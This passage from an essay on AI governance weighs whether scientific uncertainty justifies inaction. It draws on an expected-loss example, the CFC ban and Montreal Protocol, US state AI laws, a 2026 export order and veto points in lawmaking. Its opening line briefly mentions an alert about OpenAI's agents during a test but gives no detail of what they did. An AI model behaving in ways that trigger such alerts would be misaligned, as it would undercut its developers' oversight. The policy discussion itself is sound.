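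"The Triple Revolution," a 1964 memorandum on automation, predicted mass unemployment. If Congress had licensed the spread of computers as the memorandum proposed, it would have slowed a useful technology to prevent something that didn't happen. OpenAI's staff made the opposite mistake in June 2026, when they saw an alert about their agents and let the test continue.

Experts can agree on how much society would lose from a halt to AI development or from a disaster, and still disagree about whether to halt. Suppose, for illustration, that society would lose 10 units from a halt and 100 from a disaster, and that a halt would certainly prevent the disaster. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent expects to lose 5 units by continuing, so they would choose to continue, while someone who puts it at 20 per cent expects to lose 20 and would choose to halt. The two choices are equal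 at 10 per cent, and serious estimates fall on both sides of that figure.

Waiting is reasonable if better evidence will arrive in time and people can repair the damage if they guess wrong. Neither is certain with AI, because developers control much of the evidence and nobody could undo an extinction. The choice is also harder for a halt than for smaller measures. Suppose a rule on reporting incidents imposed only a small burden and helped to show whether the chance of disaster was nearer to 5 or 20 per cent. Anyone who wasn't already certain should want it. Weak evidence is therefore a good argument against an immediate halt and for making companies produce more evidence.

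### Reasons and excuses

Cases where governments acted despite scientific uncertainty can help show whether such uncertainty is a reason for inaction or an excuse. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, before scientists had settled what caused the hole.

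The chemical companies competed across borders, knew more about their products than officials did and disputed the evidence. Governments got round the problem of competition by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside the treaty, a measure similar to the penalty in the two-company example. AI is harder to regulate in one respect, because the chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas a developer that stops improving its models has little else to sell. Dasdan lists the lack of a substitute among the reasons that AI is harder to control than weapons were.

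The EU, California, New York and Illinois also passed AI laws while companies and officials were warning about competition. Those laws require developers to disclose, test or report, but none requires the whole industry to slow down. Competition is therefore a good explanation for the lack of a slowdown, but not for the lack of federal disclosure rules, which would cost companies little and apply to all of them at once.

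The American export order of June 2026 is harder to reconcile with the argument about competition. The Trump administration kept a leading American company's newest models off the market for nearly three weeks, although it feared falling behind China. Officials evidently accept some loss of speed when they believe a danger is specific and near. A lack of staff need not prevent action either, since researchers at Amazon, not a government laboratory, had found the weakness. Both obstacles matter less when someone outside the developer can demonstrate a problem.

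Uncertainty about AI is real, but officials can fairly cite it as a reason not to act only if they have tried to reduce it. In 2016 the Obama administration explained why it would not act on fears of superintelligence, but it also recommended more research. Trump, by contrast, revoked the rule that required developers to report their safety tests, and his science adviser later cited a lack of understanding as a reason to reject global rules.

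State legislators have the opposite difficulty, because they want more than their own laws can achieve. In early September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI published a letter urging the developers to work together to pace development, saying that coordinated initiatives were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Two weeks later, the subscribers sued the developers for allegedly coordinating to pace development. A single state can make a company publish its safety tests, but it can't stop a rival in another state or country, or exempt companies from federal antitrust law just by encouraging them to cooperate.

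A new law needs the consent of many people, several of whom can stop it alone. This obstacle is usually left off the list, though it fits the record better than some that are on it. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Trump put off signing his own June order after a few businessmen objected. At the UN, any permanent member of the Security Council can block a binding resolution. Declarations and voluntary promises need only the consent of those who sign them, which helps explain why warnings lead to so many of them.

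The binding measures of 2026 came from officials who did not need new approval to act. The US Commerce Secretary used existing export rules, and the European Commission gained powers that legislators had approved two years earlier. These are only two cases, and officials who can act alone may do so badly, as the secrecy of the American reviews shows. But if this explanation is right, public alarm matters most when it persuades legislators to create a power before anyone needs it. The Congress elected in November could do that for AI, if it can get a bill past a president who says he opposes robust regulation.
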